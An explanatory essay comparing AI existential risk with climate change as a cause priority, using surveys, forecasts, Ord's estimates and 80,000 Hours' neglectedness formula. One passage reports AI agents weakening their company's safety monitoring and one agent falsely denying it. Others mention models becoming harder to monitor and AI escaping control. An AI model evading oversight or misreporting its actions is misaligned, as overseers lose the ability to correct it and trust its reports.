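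*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger survey that didn't ask for probabilities, analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in mid-2024. Asked for their single greatest worry about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This suggests that most researchers don't think of extinction first. It doesn't contradict the 5% median, because someone can consider extinction possible and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

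In forecasting tournaments, participants have to defend their estimates. *Forecasting existential risk* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, spent months debating and revising their forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that the debate did little to close.

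The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI equals about 30 million expected deaths among 8 billion people. That falls between Bressler's estimates of 9 million and 83 million climate deaths, so someone who trusts the superforecasters and counts only present lives has no clear reason to put AI first. Longtermists can object that the tournament's figure excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control.

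The superforecasters have since turned out to have underestimated the speed of AI progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters on when powerful AI will arrive, but a weaker reason to distrust them on what happens afterwards.

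The same split appears in a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up so much that six years' worth would take two. The median AI forecasting expert put it at 20% and the median superforecaster at 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, so part of their disagreement with the experts is about what AI will be able to do.

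### Objections to the 1 in 10

Critics of *The Precipice* argue that Ord combines too many doubtful steps into one number. They accept even odds that AGI arrives, but ask whether it could gain enough power to dominate humanity, whether it would have a reason to, and whether its control would last. If each of those has a 1 in 10 chance, the combined probability is 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure and half his estimate of the direct risk from climate change.

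They give a reason for doubting each step. Hitler and Stalin were not the most intelligent people of their time, and they rose by taking over existing institutions and winning loyalty, which might be hard for a computer program. Ord's picture of an agent maximising a reward may not fit future systems, since people often settle for what is good enough. An AI in charge might also change its goals over time, so its rule need not be a permanent disaster.

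The total is low largely because all three steps are treated as unlikely even when the earlier ones have happened. An AI that seeks power and can take it can probably also keep it. With an 80% chance of arrival, a 10% chance that AI systems seek power together and near certainty that the remaining steps follow, the total is about 8%. Institutions are also starting to give AI the kind of access that Hitler and Stalin had to gain for themselves. The criticism is strongest on AI's motive for seeking power, because Ord's argument there relied on one way of building AI.

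Readers may also anchor on Toby Ord's estimate, a concern MichaelA raised in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Language models may now be anchored in a similar way. Kauk put the researchers' survey question to 241 models, and their median answer was exactly 10%. The middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among the researchers. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence, though nothing in the study traces it to Ord.

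Human estimates vary too much for anchoring to explain them all. They also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the same question before the discussion began.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the expected speed of change. They agree that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects, because businesses, courts and hospitals take time to change how they work. That would leave more time to notice failures and correct them.

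Their argument is more about the chance of catastrophe after advanced AI arrives than about its arrival. It is persuasive against scenarios in which AI remakes the whole economy within a couple of years, but less reassuring about a system that escapes control inside the company developing it, before anyone else has adopted it. Ord's estimate also covers a century, long enough for even slow institutions to hand AI a great deal of power.

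### How both guesses look in 2026

AGI now seems likely to arrive much sooner than Ord expected in 2020. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that is capable of taking over the world and at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He thought it unlikely to arrive within nine months but could not rule it out. In 2020, he had given a 50% chance that something similar would arrive within a century.

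Other forecasts vary with the definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Minimal AGI is a less demanding standard than Ord's. The researcher Ege Erdil put the median date for full automation at 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel. Both dates fall well within Ord's 100 years.

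The chance of catastrophe after advanced AI arrives is harder to update. Ord thought in 2024 that the shift from game-playing agents to language models had mixed effects on this risk. Language models are trained on so much human writing that they contain a great deal of information about human values, so the difficulty is now getting them to act on those values. They were also not inherently agents, and he thought their abilities might level off near those of the best people.

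These last two reassurances have weakened. Companies now use language models as agents, and in 2026 an AI disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related. Ord told Wiblin that the result was impressive.

In his 2024 assessment, Ord saw competition between AI developers as clearly bad news. Microsoft and Google had joined a race that might push developers to release systems too early and make it harder to stop if a system looked dangerous. He welcomed the government action of 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes.

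The behaviour of AI agents has since provided direct evidence that developers cannot reliably control their systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In two further cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). These cases support the premise that goals are hard to instil. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could take control permanently, since people discovered what had happened and could respond.

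AI risks may become harder to discover. Ord told Wiblin that being able to read an AI's reasoning was an extraordinary and unexpected advantage for safety. He thought research that removed this ability could be among the most harmful ever done. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

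In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained older versions of its Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The training covered only other people's choices, but the AI's misbehaviour also fell to about zero on a test where it faced a fictional dilemma itself. Training on cases like those in the test also reduced misbehaviour on it, but did not improve the results of separate audits. The experiment is encouraging because it suggests that developers can teach some good behaviour that carries over to new situations. But Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

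If the kind of AI Ord fears now has a 90% chance of arriving within the 100 years his estimate covers, and the chance of catastrophe after it arrives is still 20%, the total risk is 18%. The total would stay at 10% only if the chance of catastrophe after arrival fell to about 11%. The evidence from 2026 is too mixed to justify such a large reduction, but it doesn't confirm the original 20% either.

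## How neglectedness widens the gap

Even if AI and climate change were equally dangerous, an extra dollar could do more good if spent on reducing AI risk. People have put far more money and work into climate change, so the most valuable projects there are more likely to have funding already. 80,000 Hours includes this factor, which it calls neglectedness, when it compares problems.

### The formula

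*Against neglectedness*, an essay arguing that 80,000 Hours gives this factor too much weight, writes out the definitions. The value of an extra dollar is the product of three terms:

(good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Multiplying the three terms, scale, solvability and neglectedness, gives the good done per extra dollar, because everything else cancels. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* redefines it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

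The last term is one divided by current spending. An extra $1 million raises spending by 0.1% on a problem that gets $1 billion a year, but by only 0.001% on one that gets $100 billion.

The formula also relies on an empirical assumption that doubling spending achieves about as much in a large field as in a small one. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* argues that people take the best opportunities first, so returns diminish, most likely logarithmically. If progress is *k* × ln(*R*), where *R* is yearly spending and *k* is a constant, every doubling adds the same amount of progress, *k* × ln 2, and one more dollar adds about *k*/*R*. A field with 100 times the spending then needs 100 times as much extra money to make the same additional progress.

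80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns might increase as a very small field grows, and that neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. Few researchers try to stop ageing, for instance, partly because many scientists think it is too hard. A sceptic could say the same about AI safety. 80,000 Hours replies that society neglects existential risks for a bad reason, which is that future generations can't vote or buy things.

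The formula ranks problems only by how much good the next dollar would do, which is why Halstead can favour other problems and still want more spent on climate. He asks readers to imagine a world in which only a few hundred people considered climate change important and society spent $1 million a year on it instead of $1 trillion. Extra climate work would be extremely valuable there. Halstead thinks the other global catastrophic risks are in roughly that position now.

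### How much money and how many people

Climate finance is all public and private money spent on cutting emissions or adapting to warming, including commercial investment. In 2026, 80,000 Hours cited a total of about $1.6 trillion a year, of which philanthropists give $6–10 billion. In a newer count, Climate Policy Initiative (2026), which tracks this spending, found more than $2 trillion for 2024 and estimated $2.1 trillion for 2025. Growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to an estimated 2–3% in 2025.

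The figures for AI safety are much rougher. 80,000 Hours puts spending on AI alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control (preventing disaster if they don't) at about $1 billion a year. This upper estimate combines government spending and grants without a breakdown, and it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. On the same basis, climate change gets about $100 billion a year.

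The 80,000 Hours climate page still puts annual spending on AI risk at $10–50 million, compared with $640 billion for climate change. On those figures, climate change received 12,800 to 64,000 times as much money as AI risk. On the newest figures, it receives about 2,100 times as much. The ratio fell partly because the newest figures use a deliberately high estimate for AI, but also because AI safety has become much less neglected.

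80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, citing a 2025 count of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff. Millions of people work on climate change or global health. Spending of $1 billion would come to about $900,000 for each of the 1,100 AI staff, which suggests that actual spending is lower, even allowing for the cost of computing.

80,000 Hours' *Our list of the most pressing world problems* gives a larger figure of under 10,000 people for AI risks of all kinds, including misuse and the concentration of power. The smaller figure is the right one to compare with Ord's 1 in 10, because both concern AI systems that escape human control.

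### A worked comparison

Ord's estimate of the existential risk from unaligned AI is 100 times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change. Climate finance of $1.6 trillion is 1,600 times the $1 billion for AI. If the two problems are equally solvable, an extra dollar does 100 × 1,600, or 160,000, times as much good on AI. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumptions | Risk, AI ÷ climate | Spending, climate ÷ AI | Solvability, AI ÷ climate | Value of a dollar, AI ÷ climate |
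|---|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, $1.6 trillion | 100 | 1,600 | 1 | 160,000 |
| All climate finance, $2.1 trillion | 100 | 2,100 | 1 | 210,000 |
| Government and grant money only, $100 billion | 100 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 |
| The same, with climate ten times as solvable | 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Equal risks, philanthropic climate money only ($8 billion), climate ten times as solvable | 1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

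In the last row, a dollar does about 1.25 times as much good on climate as on AI. But this row compares philanthropic money for climate with a figure for AI that includes government money. If philanthropists provide less than $800 million of the $1 billion for AI, comparing philanthropic money alone puts AI slightly ahead again.

The third row is the best starting point because it counts the same kinds of money for both causes. In that row, AI risk is 100 times as high as climate risk and receives a hundredth of the spending, so AI leads by a factor of 10,000. Either advantage alone would keep AI ahead unless climate change were more than 100 times as solvable. Adding Ord's indirect climate risk lowers the risk ratio to between 9 and 50, and AI's lead to between 900 and 5,000. If only people alive now are counted, AI still leads by a factor of about 1,000, because its expected 800 million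 deaths are about ten times Bressler's 83 million from 4.1°C of warming.

Solvability is the hardest of the three factors to estimate. 80,000 Hours accepts that climate change is probably more solvable than AI risk, because people can check progress by measuring emissions and many policies have already worked. German subsidies helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020, and British emissions per person have fallen by a third since 2007. Work on AI risk has no comparable measure of progress, and researchers disagree radically about what needs to be done.

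80,000 Hours does offer one guess about AI: it is plausible that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risks by 1%, saving 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. That is perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save over a career by earning money and donating it to global health. If the 1% means 1% of a 10% risk, rather than one percentage point, each person saves 800 lives, about twice as many as through global health donations.

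This guess implies a figure for solvability. Going from 1,000 people to 10,000 takes a little over three doublings. If that lowers the risk from 10% to 9%, each doubling solves about 3% of the problem. If it lowers the risk only to 9.9%, each doubling solves about 0.3%. With the 0.3% figure, climate change would be about 330 times as solvable as AI risk even if one doubling of effort solved climate change completely. That is not enough to offset the 10,000 in the third row, though it would be more than enough if the two risks were equal.

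The ranking therefore depends mainly on whether AI risk is anywhere near Ord's estimate and whether extra safety work reduces it at all. More precise spending figures would change the size of AI's lead but probably not the order. Someone who thinks AI risk is tiny, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, can accept all the spending figures and still rank climate change first.

80,000 Hours doesn't take the largest ratios literally either, though its framework can rate some problems as 10,000 times more effective to work on than others. A very high score may reflect a mistake, work on a less pressing problem can turn out to be useful in unexpected ways, and the largest and most neglected problems tend to be harder to solve. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when the estimated difference is at least a hundredfold, and considers anything below about thirtyfold a close call. A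 comparison that uses the highest of Ord's figures for indirect climate risk, counts only government and grant money, and treats climate change as ten times as solvable puts AI ahead by a factor of 90, just short of the hundredfold threshold.

### Solar farms and profitable investment

A company that builds a solar farm to sell electricity adds to climate finance, even if its owners don't care about the climate. Households that buy rooftop panels also add to it, and ImpactAlpha's *Global climate finance surpasses $2 trillion globally in 2024* credits them with much of the recent growth. Private money made up 66% of climate finance in 2024, according to Policy Center for the New South's *The New Architects of Climate Action* (2026). The paper argues that investors seek returns and do not always serve climate goals, especially adaptation to warming.

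Critics object that the $2.1 trillion exaggerates how much people are doing about climate change because it includes commercial investment. They are right, and 80,000 Hours leaves that investment out of its $100 billion figure. This reduces AI's lead in neglectedness from a factor of 210,000 to 10,000.

But the solar farms still reduce emissions, whatever their owners' motives. The 80,000 Hours framework counts only deliberate effort as spending, then lowers the solvability score to compensate, because businesses will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Anyone who leaves the solar farms out of the spending total should therefore expect doubling that total to achieve less.

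The same rule applies to AI. Companies have commercial reasons to build systems that do what customers ask, and some of their staff expect this commercial work to deal with the danger. If those staff are right, extra safety funding would achieve less than the formula suggests.

### What the problem needs

Some effective altruists argue that effort should be measured against what a problem requires. By that standard, climate change is badly neglected. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (2026) estimates that at least $6.2 trillion a year is needed, about three times current investment. Critics compare the neglectedness argument to refusing to join an army in wartime because it already has plenty of soldiers.

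Defenders reply that the world faces several serious problems at once, and that hardly anyone is working on some of them. An extra dollar can do less good on a problem that has a third of the money it needs than on one that has almost none. AI safety presumably has a shortfall too, although nobody knows how much work would be enough.

The objection raises a good question about diminishing returns. If the thousandth wind farm prevents as much carbon dioxide as the first, climate spending may stay almost as effective until the need is met. Suppose that $6.2 trillion a year would solve the problem and that every dollar up to that amount did equal good. Doubling today's $2.1 trillion would then solve about half of what remains. If doubling AI safety work solved only 1% of its problem, climate change would be about 50 times as solvable. AI's lead in the second row of the table would fall from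 a factor of 210,000 to about 4,000, or to about 40 if the two risks were equal.

### Small grants that move large budgets

Climate donations can pay for research or lobbying that changes how governments spend billions. Suppose lobbying funded by a $1 million grant leads a government to move $100 million into climate projects that are twice as effective. The extra benefit equals that of $100 million in ordinary climate spending, so the grant does 100 times as much good as spending $1 million on ordinary climate projects. That would cancel AI's entire spending advantage in the third row.

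80,000 Hours accepts much of this. It notes on its climate page that someone who reaches a position of power can direct a lot of resources. It also considers some climate work neglected, including clean energy technology and research on how warming interacts with other catastrophic risks. It estimates that a carefully chosen $10 donation could cut emissions by more than a person would by halving their own carbon footprint. The framework includes a warning that a narrow, well-chosen problem will usually look better than a broad one, as malaria does compared with global health.

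AI grants can also influence far more money than they spend. Companies invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year in developing AI, and a grant could support a safety method or law that changes how they do it. An exceptional climate grant may well do more good than an average AI grant, but this doesn't show that the best climate grant does more good than the best AI grant.

In 80,000 Hours' framework, the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median person. So someone with rare expertise in electricity grids could do more good working on climate than in a mediocre AI job, even if AI is the more pressing problem.

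### AI risk as a prominent issue

In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". 80,000 Hours recounts that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the heads of the leading AI companies, Pope Francis and King Charles have all since warned about AI. It may therefore seem odd to still call AI risk neglected.

80,000 Hours replies that talking about AI is different from working to make it safe, and that only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. However, it also counts active supporters as a resource in its framework, treating 100 million of them as equivalent to $10 billion a year, ten times its estimate of AI safety spending. Most people who worry about AI aren't active supporters, but they could become active.

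Public concern also tends to bring in money. If spending on AI safety rose to $10 billion a year and nothing else changed, AI's lead in the third row would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. AI's advantage from neglectedness therefore shrinks as more people accept the argument for working on it. 80,000 Hours already points readers towards less crowded AI problems, such as preventing anyone from using AI to seize power, which only tens of people focus on.

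### How the 80,000 Hours list has changed

Global catastrophic risks ranked third on 80,000 Hours' first list of problems, published in 2014. AI has ranked first since 2016. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the scores at that time made AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area.

80,000 Hours later stopped publishing numerical scores. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, it explained that its views had not really been based on the rough estimates, which made those views look more precise than they were. It now ranks problems by an overall judgement of the three factors, so correcting one number in the formula would not automatically change a problem's rank.

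80,000 Hours removed climate change from its top group of problems in October 2024 for three main reasons. Climate finance had nearly doubled since the organization's 2022 review, from $640 billion to $1.265 trillion a year. Progress on policy and technology had made extreme warming less likely. Climate change was also much less likely to cause extinction than AI, pandemics or nuclear war. 80,000 Hours judged that these reasons outweighed climate change's greater solvability, and ranked the problem roughly level with global health.

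80,000 Hours also passed on a warning from Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, that much of the world's climate policy and technology could be settled within 10 to 15 years, before people starting their careers now reach their most influential positions. This is a reason to choose AI over climate only if AI leaves them more time, and 80,000 Hours thinks AGI could arrive by 2030. It would have to reply that newcomers can contribute to AI safety quickly because the field is so small.

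The 2024 review predicted that climate would remain far better funded than the top problems even if Donald Trump won that November's election and American policy stalled. Trump won, and Climate Policy Initiative estimates that global climate finance still grew in 2025.

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping the world through the arrival of AGI. In June, its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* added the use of AI to seize power near the top of the list and merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict. 80,000 Hours called its focus on AI a significant bet and acknowledged that progress might stall or the risks might be lower than it thinks.

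By March 2026, climate change was last on 80,000 Hours' main list of problems, below great power war, factory farming, wild animal suffering and global health, though the organization considers even the problems near the bottom far more pressing than those most people work on.

80,000 Hours also says that it no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and that its views on them will probably go out of date. Its ranking of climate change therefore depends largely on the 2024 review. Outdated spending figures are unlikely to matter much, since even halving climate finance would only halve its ratio to AI spending. New evidence that warming makes war between major powers more likely could matter more.

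Doubts about AI risk would not necessarily make climate change the top priority. 80,000 Hours says that if it gave up its views on AGI, existential risk and future generations, factory farming and global health would become higher priorities. If it also stopped counting animal welfare, its top problem might be global health.
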